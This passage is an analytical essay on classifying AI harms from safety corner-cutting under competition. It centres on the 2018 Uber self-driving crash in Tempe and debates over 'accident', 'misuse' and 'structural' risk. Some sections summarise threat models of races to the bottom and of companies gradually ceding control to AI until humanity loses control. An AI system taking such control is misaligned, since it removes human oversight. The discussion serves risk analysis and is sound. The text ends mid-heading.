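# Safety corner-cutting under competitive pressure: accident, structural risk or organizational failure?

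## How AI risks are divided, and one crash that tests the division

Companies and states that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often race one another. Each expects to lose market share, funding, prestige or, in the case of states, perhaps security if a rival gets there first. This expected loss is competitive pressure. Safety work takes time, so a developer under this pressure may skip a test or weaken a safeguard to keep up. If people then get hurt, the harm is hard to classify, because nobody wanted it but someone knowingly took the risk, and the competition gave them a reason to.

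Corner-cutting means skipping, shortening or weakening a safety measure that the actor knows of and could have carried out. A developer who releases a system with a flaw that nobody suspected has made a mistake but has not cut a corner, and neither has a laboratory that omits a test no one yet knows how to run. Corner-cutting also differs from malice, because someone who cuts corners would much prefer to avoid harm but accepts a higher chance of it. Some cases fall between a mistake and corner-cutting, such as when an organization does not know of a danger because it never asked anyone to look.

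### Misuse, accident and structure

AI risks are usually divided into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when a forger makes a fake video of a politician or an attacker turns a self-navigating drone into a bomb. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended, and the standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), described this division as the prevailing approach in the field. The article is the source of most later discussion of "structural" risk from AI.

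Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Proposed remedies then focus on that step too. People worried about misuse propose restricting access to dangerous tools and punishing culprits, while people worried about accidents try to make systems more robust and easier to inspect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see value in these efforts, but think the chain is often much longer, with more places to intervene. Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking railway timetables forced the European powers into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization and so helped to start and widen the war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if the reading is right, a technology contributed to a catastrophe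 while working as designed and without anyone misusing it.

So they add a structural perspective, which asks how incentives and environment contributed to a risk. It runs in two directions.

One structural risk is that AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to do something costly or dangerous. The main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state with purely defensive motives might feel that it had to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve an AI system.

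In the other direction, structure affects AI. Existing competition, laws and institutions shape how people build and use AI systems, including in cases that at first look like plain accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who knew that autonomous weapons could fail badly and expected the United States to pursue them only if its adversaries did and gained an operational advantage from them. If corner-cutting under competitive pressure is a structural risk at all, it belongs in this second direction.

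Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a counterfactual to separate structural causes from ordinary ones. The misuse and accident perspectives each focus on a single agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, who could have significantly reduced the chance of harm by behaving differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk "would basically be left unchanged even after a change in one agent's behavior". Under the resulting single-actor test, a risk counts as structural if changing one actor's behaviour would not have much reduced the chance of harm. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Whittlestone builds on their article in a later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, adding that many hikers might trigger the slide, so a policy of stopping hikers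 works only if it stops every one of them.

The same post includes a warning about the word "structural", which Whittlestone uses primarily for a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. Asking what share of AI risk "is structural" therefore makes little sense, though one can still ask how important the structural causes of a given risk are. The single-actor test, by contrast, sorts risks into structural and non-structural. Both usages go back to the 2019 article, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion.

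### The crash in Tempe

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of how structure affects AI was a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take control if needed. Whittlestone's post wrongly calls the victim the car's passenger. The employee, who was unhurt, was the only person in the car.

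The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and, under its regulations, does not assign fault or legal liability. Its investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash using data from the car's radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

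| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Staying still, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
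| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path; collision imminent |

Two features of the design explain this sequence. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object and could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by continuously tracking someone as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

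About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but at 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked. Uber had programmed the system to then hold back for one second, which its engineers called action suppression. After that second, preventing the crash still required harder braking than Uber allowed, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

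The operator was meant to be the safeguard against all this, but she was streaming a television show on her phone, which lay low in the centre console. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where the crash happened on the next lap. On that lap, she looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

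She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the well-documented tendency of people who supervise a machine to pay less attention the more reliably it works. Watching television at the wheel was still a choice, and Uber's rules forbade phone use and warned that operators could lose their jobs for it. But a company that relies on human monitors can expect some of them to stop paying attention.

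### Why the car did not brake

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in their February 2019 article that the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash. By their account, engineers had purposely turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make their car look bad next to competitors'. The engineers made this and other dangerous trade-offs under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The NTSB's final report, adopted nine months after the article, supports only some of this account.

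The car had two emergency braking systems, and each was the subject of a separate decision. Volvo's factory-installed system could detect pedestrians and brake for them, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo and Uber both gave technical reasons: their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake module could not rank commands if both systems sent one. Volvo's system might have saved Herzberg. Volvo ran 20 simulated variations of her walk across the road, assuming perfect sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

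The second decision was to build a one-second pause into Uber's own software. Uber told the NTSB that without the pause, false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. This is recognizably the "overly sensitive" brake of the 2019 article. But the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and by then the hardest braking Uber permitted could only have made the impact less severe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe in effect combined the motive for this decision with the likely consequences of the first.

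A worry about false alarms can also be a concern for safety. A test car that brakes hard for no reason risks being hit from behind, and of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's cars had in autonomous mode in about 18 months before Tempe, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle struck the test car. The NTSB does not connect those collisions with false alarms, so they are only a reason to take Uber's explanation seriously. Even if that explanation is right, the design was poor, because the operator got no warning when the pause began, although the pause was partly meant to give her time to take over.

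The NTSB report does not mention rivals or the new chief executive. This does not refute the claim of competitive pressure, because the companies themselves gave the stated reasons for both decisions, and an agency that does not assign blame had little reason to look for other motives. The evidence of pressure comes from the press and is decent but mostly anonymous. Business Insider, summarizing the *New York Times*, reported that Uber's cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions, and that employees were anxious to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a test ride planned for April 2018. Google's cars went about 5,600 miles between interventions, according to the *Times* report as relayed by Boing Boing (2018). According to the same report, Khosrowshahi had considered closing the unit when he took over but had since become convinced of its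 importance, which makes the threat to the unit less immediate than Zwetsloot and Dafoe imply. In a later Business Insider investigation, probably the source for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's version, insiders said that the unit's leaders wanted to impress him with a demonstration ride. When employees asked Khosrowshahi about that investigation at a company meeting, he conceded several times that "we have screwed up", as reported in Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

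The pressure was probably real, then. What remains unproven is the particular link from pressure to brakes.

### The second operator

Uber's decision to remove the second operator from its test cars fits the idea of corner-cutting better than either of the decisions about braking. Until the autumn of 2017, the cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log what the system did. Uber then fitted a tablet that made the logging easier and gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it put more test vehicles on the road. That explanation is the closest thing in the NTSB report to an admission that Uber gave up a safeguard to move faster. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of safety and increased the demands on the remaining operator, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

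Some employees had misgivings at the time (Fortune, 2018), and one of Uber's competitors, General Motors' Cruise, used two operators in each car (Fortune, 2019). Days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed the unit's leaders. In the email, which was leaked, he warned of frequent accidents, according to Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (the headline has the month wrong). Miller also complained that some operators lacked proper training or vetting, and he asked Uber to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

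Both conditions for corner-cutting hold here. Uber knew of the measure because it had been using it, and it could have continued to do so. The conditions also hold for the cameras that Uber had pointed at its operators. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a violation. The case of the Volvo brakes is less clear because running the two systems together took engineering work, but Uber did that work after the crash. It changed the frequency of its own radars, agreed with Volvo which system's commands would take priority, and had the Volvo brakes active when it resumed testing in December 2018.

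Other failings look more like ignorance that came from not looking for risks. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognized the risk of automation complacency. Uber's self-driving unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, filled that role alongside other duties. But the unit knew about some of the risks. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Operators also met jaywalkers routinely and trained for them on a closed course with motorized dummies, yet the software they supervised had no provision for pedestrians crossing mid-block.

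### One set of facts, four descriptions

The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate means of dealing with complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the values, attitudes and competencies that an organization brings to managing safety. Two more factors lay outside the company. Herzberg crossed the road outside a crosswalk, with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment, and Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee the testing of automated vehicles. Arizona had no special requirements for developers who tested with a person in the car, whereas California required them to apply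 for a permit.

Readers can take four quite different lessons from this.

On the first view, harm from corner-cutting is an accident with structural causes. In the table of the last six seconds, the crash looks like a system failure. The software misclassified a pedestrian and mispredicted her path, which is almost word for word the standard example of accident risk. The pressures on the engineers explain why the system was in that state. Some people reject the word "accident," including the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, who wrote in a concurring statement that the event "was not an accident" because it was predictable and avoidable.

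A second view is that the people involved were responding to incentives. Their cars kept missing a target, a rival was far ahead, a demonstration ride was planned, and the state required almost nothing of them. Other people in their place might well have done the same, so on this view the harm is a structural risk. Whether Tempe passes the single-actor test depends on which harm is meant. An attentive operator could probably have saved Herzberg, but she would have done little to make the next company's test cars safer.

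The third view, which draws on the NTSB's phrase about safety culture, is that the harm is an organizational failure. A unit with a safety manager, a second operator and someone checking the recordings might have faced the same market without killing anyone. In an overview of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues list organizational risk separately from the race between developers.

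The fourth concerns who knew what, and when. Recklessness is consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk of harm; negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable actor would take, whether or not one noticed the risk. Miller's email went to people with the power to act on it. On this view, corner-cutting is reckless or negligent risk-taking, and competition is at most part of the motive. Prosecutors in the Tempe case charged one person, the operator, with negligent homicide, according to the press coverage collected in techyes' *Uber self driving crash fatal arizona update*.

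## First view: an accident with structural causes

Safety engineers use the word "accident" without implying, as everyday speech often does, that nobody could have prevented the event. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on building safety into complex systems, defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss. The loss can be a death, an injury, pollution, damaged property or a failed mission. The definition applies whether or not anyone foresaw the event, and regardless of who was at fault.

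Most harm from corner-cutting easily fits the definition of an accident. A developer that skips a test to beat a rival chooses to skip it and to release the product, but it neither plans nor wants the injuries that follow. Those injuries are an accident even if the danger was obvious, and even if the developer should have foreseen them and deserves punishment.

Other fields that deal with dangerous technology use similar definitions. A European railway directive, quoted in Fraunhofer's *Accident*, a collection of official definitions, defines an accident as an "unwanted or unintended" sudden event with harmful consequences. A European nuclear text in the same collection explicitly includes operating errors. One definition in the US Department of Energy (DOE) glossary entry *Accident* is an unplanned event that resulted in, or suggests, a failure of safety management, barriers or controls.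 Someone who uses the word in that sense is more likely to be investigating management than excusing it.

Leveson's appendix describes an accident as "undesired and unplanned", while a chapter in the same book has "undesired or unplanned". The difference matters if a firm is certain its product will injure some customers, regrets this and sells it anyway. Those injuries are undesired but arguably not unplanned, so they count as accidents only under the version with "or". Harm from ordinary corner-cutting fits both versions because the developer is taking a chance and hopes no harm will result, but it becomes harder to call the harm "unplanned" as it approaches certainty.

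Leveson's later slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, treat "accident", "mishap" and "loss" as synonyms and include intentional losses, such as those from security breaches. An attack is undesired by the people it harms, even though the attacker wanted it. But if sabotage can be an accident, the word no longer contrasts with misuse. Keeping that contrast requires using a narrower definition and specifying whose intentions count.

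"Blame is not an engineering concept; it is a legal or moral one," Leveson writes. She separates accidents from fault because investigators looking for a culprit tend to stop when they find a suitable person, and their explanation is then often too shallow to prevent the next loss. The Tempe prosecution, for example, stopped at the operator. Leveson also cites research in which people high in an organization tended to blame workers for accidents, while people lower down tended to blame the organization.

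### How competition leads to accidents

Structural causes are central to Leveson's account of accidents, and she rejects the idea that major accidents are usually unlucky coincidences. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant's refrigeration system, flare tower, vent scrubber, alarms and water curtain were all out of action at the time. Leveson traces these failures to systemic causes that had existed long before the leak, although the combination looks like bad luck if one considers only that night.

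Her explanation draws on Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher. Rasmussen argued that organizations under pressure to cut costs in an aggressive, competitive environment drift towards the limits of safe behaviour, even if nobody decides to be unsafe. Managers in different parts of a company each save a little time or money without seeing how much of the safety margin their colleagues have already used up, and eventually a single act sets off an accident. Rasmussen thought this drift should be predictable and potentially controllable, because people are optimizing rather than acting at random.

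If he is right, competitive pressure is one of the ordinary explanations of accidents, so its presence is no reason to stop calling a harm an accident. Leveson adds that once a system has drifted far enough, the particular events that trigger the loss hardly matter, because something else would have led to it. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's single-actor test, so the same harm can be an accident by Leveson's definition and structural by theirs.

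Rasmussen's theory describes a gradual loss of safety that no single person may notice, so it fits some cases of corner-cutting better than others. A developer that drops a known test two weeks before a launch is making a more deliberate choice. The theory helps explain the pressure on that developer, but it is less useful for explaining why this developer gave in. Case histories of disasters also cannot show how many companies faced the same pressure and stayed safe.

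### Structure as a perspective

The forum post on structural risk mentioned earlier, which Sam Clarke wrote with Whittlestone and published in January 2022, reaches a similar position from the AI side. They had been confused about which cases counted as "structural risk", including that of AI developers with incentives to skimp on safety mechanisms. They resolved this by treating structure as "first and foremost" a perspective. The Uber crash could then be an accident, involving some incompetence by the engineers, and also have structural causes, by which they mean incentives that make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do harm.

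Whittlestone and Clarke therefore warn against asking what share of AI risk is structural. Every car crash has a physical explanation, but nobody asks what share of crashes is physical. They would rather ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other interventions. They accept that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as that person says this is what they mean and accepts that the category's boundaries will be vague.

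Some of their other examples suggest that "accident with structural causes" covers only part of the harm from corner-cutting. In one, researchers' desire for reputation, or the requirement to publish, leads to the spread of language models that others use to produce misinformation, which the post describes as misuse with structural causes. By the same reasoning, if a developer rushes out a model without testing its safeguards against criminals, and a criminal exploits it, the result is misuse as AI researchers use the term. Yet the developer cut a corner in the same way and for the same reason as one whose system malfunctions.

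In another example, competent people with no bad intentions gradually hand control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise remain economically or militarily competitive. Whittlestone and Clarke place this outside both accidents and misuse because it requires neither incompetence nor malice. Leveson's definition of an accident does not require incompetence, so it could include the eventual catastrophe, although a handover that takes years is hard to describe as an event. Her definition suits the first view better because a highly competent developer can still gamble on skipping a test.

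Clarke later withdrew the post's claim that the Uber crash could be "well-described" as an accident, suggesting instead that it could partly be described as one. Clarke had accepted a commenter's objection that engineers who turned off an emergency brake must have realized this would probably make the car less safe. (The investigators' report shows that the brake story is doubtful.) Clarke had also come to find sorting risks rather confusing. One could call a risk an accident if it is mostly due to incompetence, misuse if mostly due to malicious intent, and structural if mostly due to incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means. By then, Clarke thought the important point was that things go wrong through malicious intent, incompetence and incentives, often in a complicated mixture.

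This damages the first view less than it may seem to. Clarke gave up on "accident" as a label for harm due mainly to incompetence, whereas the engineering definition does not rank causes. But Clarke's retreat does count against the hope that a label will show which cause mattered most.

### Krueger's objection

The best-known attack on the word "accident" came a year later in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a short post on the forum LessWrong by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023). The post is about existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Krueger thinks most such risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently, as he would with any unregulated technology that can seriously harm outsiders. He notes that even well-known stories of AI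 catastrophe feature races and teams that rationalize cutting corners when they should know better.

Krueger thinks that calling the result an accident absolves the people who researched, built and deployed the system. He says they should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. He does not accept good intentions as an excuse, or a failure to predict exactly how the system would go wrong. But he does not think "misuse" is right either, because it suggests a villain who got what they wanted. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he writes, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. This describes corner-cutting under competition well, except that the benefit may go to a firm or a state.

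Many of the replies challenged his understanding of "accident". John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, associates the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated, because that is how industrial accidents usually happen. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, noted that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. He also found it natural to say that someone who drove with their eyes closed on a dare had "accidentally" crashed into a shop. Erich Grunewald added that people in aviation call crashes accidents even though everyone knows some will happen and manufacturers take the risk very seriously.

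Some evidence also supports Krueger's reading. Olivier Coutu replied that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident", and that a child who breaks a vase and says "it was an accident" is trying to escape blame. Byrnes answered that the parents will probably say "you should have been more careful", which concedes that it was an accident and blames the child anyway. In public health, *The Global Challenge of Child Injury Prevention* attributes a long neglect of prevention to the traditional view of children's injuries as accidents, meaning random and unpredictable events. If that is right, the choice of word can affect what people do. But the effect of the word is hard to separate from that of the fatalism behind it, and aviation has kept the word without giving up on prevention.

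Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that whether "accident" implies nobody is to blame depends on context. When a company has put a product on the market, calling a disaster an accident leads people to ask why the company did not deal with the problem. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and still blame Boeing. Shah agreed that in other contexts "accident" does suggest that nobody is to blame. But to him, "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organization was in the wrong. This is awkward for Krueger, who wants to hold developers responsible and also prefers to call the risk structural. Krueger replied that Shah had a good point, but he still thought that "structural" often described reality better. He worried that people would otherwise conclude that developers simply needed to be more careful, and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

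Harsher words also have drawbacks. When another commenter proposed "gross negligence" or "recklessness", Rob Bensinger, who also writes about AI risk, objected that researchers who hear about "recklessness risk" will think that they do not feel reckless at work and decide the warning is not about them. He argued that the debate would then be about developers' psychology when it should be about the AI's properties. He was content with the vaguer "accident", though his main complaint was that it sounds minor.

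### The word and the causes

Krueger later added a note to his post saying that his main objection was to using "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, rather than to either word. Byrnes agreed that it was a poor dichotomy for catastrophic risk from AI. If two countries each told a powerful AI system to win a war, and everyone died in the crossfire, he would not call the result an accident or misuse. But he wanted to keep the distinction between AI doing what its designers intended and AI doing what they never wanted. He found that newcomers tend to assume warnings about AI killing people are about someone using it to kill, and that the word "accident" helps to correct them.

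Krueger replied that "a known side-effect is not an accident." He also asked Bensinger whether "intending" an outcome meant seeking it or merely knowing that one's actions would predictably cause it. Under Leveson's definition, harm from corner-cutting is still an accident, because knowing about a risk is different from planning a loss. But Krueger has the better argument when the developer knows the side effect will happen. Whether or not we call the harm an accident, an account of corner-cutting therefore has to state what the developer knew and how likely it thought the harm was.

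Byrnes also proposed a way to test how much of the dispute was about language. He imagined a browser extension that replaced every "accident" in an article about AI risk with "incident that was not specifically intended & desired" by the people who ran the code of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Krueger said he would still object, for two reasons. The first was again about language, since he thought people who write "accident" often go on to argue as if nobody could have foreseen the result. The second was that even the long definition assumes there is such a thing as "the AGI code", which rules out many of the ways things could go wrong. This second objection is about how a catastrophe would happen, so no definition of "accident" will settle it.

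The same disagreement came up over a chart Byrnes had drawn. It focused on a single team trying to build an AGI without causing a catastrophe, and included a manual for doing so. Krueger complained that the chart wrongly separated getting everyone to follow the manual from solving coordination problems. He also thought that people could coordinate to avoid building dangerous systems at all. Byrnes said he had never meant to suggest that developers could follow the manual without coordination. He thought the manual was necessary, though not enough, because he doubted that anyone could put off AGI forever.

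Krueger's point about the manual matters more for corner-cutting. David Johnston, another commenter, remarked that solving the technical problem of making AI do what people want would seem to address accident risk but not structural risk. He thought that reducing structural risk mainly requires finding out which actions are dangerous and stopping people from taking them. A better manual will not stop a developer that is prepared to skip a test it already knows how to run, although more research might make safety measures cheaper or quicker and so reduce the temptation to skip them.

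## Second view: a structural risk

A developer may skip a safety test it knows how to run because of competitive pressure that any other developer in its position would feel just as strongly. People who call race-driven corner-cutting a structural risk consider this the most important fact about it. They think competition explains why a particular developer gave in, and that the public would therefore face about the same danger if a different developer were in the lead.

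The argument has four steps:

1. Safety work takes time, so a developer that does more of it than its rivals releases its products later.
2. Releasing later costs the developer customers, investors and staff, and it loses ground.
3. A less cautious developer takes its place.
4. The public therefore faces roughly the same danger as before, from a different company.

If all four steps hold, race-driven corner-cutting meets the single-actor test for structural risk, because one developer's decision to be careful changes who is likely to cause the harm without much changing its likelihood.

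The second step is most plausible when the harm falls on outsiders. Parents will pay extra for a safer car seat, so its maker can win customers by being careful. The buyer of an AI system has much less reason to pay for tests that protect strangers. The third step requires a rival that is close behind and less careful. If the nearest rival is two years behind, a developer can spend another month on testing without being overtaken. The argument is therefore weaker for a market with one dominant company.

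### Google DeepMind's definition

Google DeepMind has published a definition of structural risk that closely resembles the single-actor test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways AI could severely harm humanity into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems and "which would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by changing one AI system's goals or safety controls. Rohin Shah, the lead author, took part in the debate about the word "accident", and Allan Dafoe is a co-author.

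In a mistake, by contrast, an AI system directly causes harm without knowing that its outputs would have consequences its developer did not intend. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut.

Suppose the developer of this agent plans eight weeks of testing but cuts it to four when a rival announces a launch. A test scheduled for week six would have revealed the problem with maintenance. The developer sells the agent without running that test, and the agent blacks out a city.

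The blackout is a mistake under DeepMind's definition, regardless of why nobody caught the fault. A single developer facing competition could do little about the risk that some poorly tested agent would cause a blackout, even though this one does not look like a structural risk because the developer could have prevented it by finishing the tests. Suppose that three other companies were ready to sell the same electricity utility a similar agent after four weeks of testing. If the first developer had kept to its schedule, the utility would have bought from one of the others, and the city might well have lost power anyway.

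Shah and colleagues allow for such overlaps. They call their four areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and suggest combining the remedies from each in mixed cases. The remedies for mistakes include testing and releasing a system in stages. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer can hardly provide. The imaginary developer needs both kinds of remedy, because testing would have caught the fault, but the developer also had to be able to take the extra four weeks.

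The example also shows a weakness in the paper's reasons for leaving both areas out of scope. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside partly because standard safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work as well for AI. That holds only if developers do the safety engineering. They recognize that competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety, and they call for broader agreement on standards to prevent one. Without that agreement, mistakes could be a larger problem than they assume.

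Read literally, the definition could also make the blackout a structural harm even if the company had no competitors, because it refers to "one person's behaviour" and a company consists of many people. Suppose an engineer objects to the shorter schedule and her managers overrule her. Changing her behaviour would not have prevented the blackout, and perhaps changing any one manager's behaviour would not have either. The argument about races therefore needs a stricter definition, in which the single actor is a whole company or state.

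### Why replacing one company may not help

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives the fullest account of how a dangerous process could continue even if its participants change. He starts with the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also "agent-agnostic" because different people can lead at different times and the group still gets there. Critch notes that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

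One of Critch's examples is a race to the bottom on safety standards among AI companies, in which any company that tries to keep its standards falls behind. The race continues because competitive pressure works as a control loop. A company that slows down loses business to faster ones, which pushes it to catch up. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would therefore not be enough to stop the race. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept, argued in a comment under the name tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer, and the structure of the market, explain such outcomes better than the conduct of particular firms.

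Critch illustrates the idea with several versions of a story about companies that gradually hand their operations to AI. The companies automate management first in one version and engineering first in another, but humanity loses control and dies out in both. The stories make the concept clear, but they are weak evidence for it because Critch wrote them to end the same way. Critch also acknowledges that industries have sometimes raced to the top or the middle on safety, and that competition probably works differently across industries. So competitive pressure could be a robust process in general without always pushing safety down.

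*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) adds an explanation of where the pressure comes from. It sorts structural risks into three groups. "Antecedent structural causes" are conditions that exist before an AI hazard and help to produce it. For example, an economic or geopolitical race can lead a competitor to release an unsafe model before testing it thoroughly. "Antecedent AI system causes" start with the technology, as when social media algorithms change what people believe. The third group is harmful feedback loops, which the May 2025 version treats as especially dangerous because they can drive escalation.

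Kilian offers the race between AI developers as an intuitive example of such a loop. Companies that want to stay ahead deploy their systems sooner and may cut corners on safety. Governments also increase public investment in AI for national security, which intensifies the commercial race and may shorten schedules further. Measures against a rival state can also reinforce the loop. Kilian argues that US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China created a black market and accelerated China's efforts to make its own.

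If this is right, a company that replaced its reckless chief executive with a careful one would still face the same rivals, and its government would still want to stay ahead of other governments. This partly supports Critch's claim. Kilian shows how the links could reinforce one another but does not measure their strength, and proposes studying them through simulations and scenario exercises. If several links are weak, the loop might lose its force if one large company dropped out.

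### States without a common authority

The argument is strongest when the competitors are states. Companies in the same country are subject to legislatures, agencies and courts that can impose the same rules on all of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the main obstacle is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. States have no legitimate authority above them to impose common rules. A government that wants all states to test their military AI properly has to persuade its rivals to do so and then find out whether they have.

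Bob Work said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. If every state followed this policy of restraint, none would move first. But a military that waits until it is certain of being behind may be unable to catch up, and its rivals have a strong incentive to hide their progress. The likely result, as Kilian describes it, is that a state that distrusts an adversary's restraint may pre-emptively put untested AI into its strategic defences, whether or not the adversary was planning to do the same.

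Competition between states can also weaken the rules that bind companies. In one of Critch's stories, some countries loosen their regulations to attract highly automated companies, and stricter countries have to do the same or lose significance. If this happened in reality, a national regulator would be in much the same position as the cautious developer in the four-step argument.

The lack of a common authority makes cooperation hard but not impossible. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They think such agreements need a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, technical means of monitoring and a credible way to punish violations. Both examples fit the structural view well because they bound competing parties together. The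 missile treaty bound the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Montreal Protocol bound many states.

### Ten percent against 99 percent

States may also accept much greater dangers than companies would. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, classify the AI race as an "environmental/structural" cause of risk and argue that competitors may risk extinction to avoid their own defeat. For example, leaders who have a 99 percent chance of losing a war unless they deploy an AI system might well deploy it, even if it has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

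Whether that choice makes sense depends on how bad they consider defeat (*D*) and the catastrophe (*C*). If deploying the system removes any chance of defeat, and holding back removes any chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is 0.10 × *C* from deploying and 0.99 × *D* from holding back. Deploying has the lower expected loss if *C* is less than 9.9 times *D*. The leaders therefore can't decide just by comparing 10 percent with 99 percent unless they consider the two losses fairly similar in size.

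The result also depends on how much the system would reduce the chance of defeat. If it left the leaders with a 50 percent chance of defeat, deploying would make sense only if the catastrophe were less than 4.9 times as bad as losing the war.

Whose losses the leaders count matters even more. Suppose a country has 5 percent of the world's population and the catastrophe is human extinction. If its leaders care only about their own citizens and think defeat would be half as bad as all of them dying, *C* is twice *D* and they should deploy. *C* rises to 40 times *D* if they give every human life the same weight, and then they should not deploy. Leaders who expect to be killed after a defeat might see little difference between the two outcomes and accept almost any risk of catastrophe.

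The structural argument also assumes that the rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway. If the leaders' system would replace the rival's and is equally dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent whatever they do, so even a mild dislike of defeat is a reason to deploy. But if both systems run, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance rises to 19 percent. By holding back, the leaders could avoid almost half of that risk.

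Much of the case for the structural view depends on this difference. Being careful helps if every careless actor adds to the danger, but it changes little if a careless actor takes the careful one's place. In the blackout example, the utility wanted one agent, so one developer could replace another. Military systems in rival states are more likely to run side by side.

### The missing decision-maker

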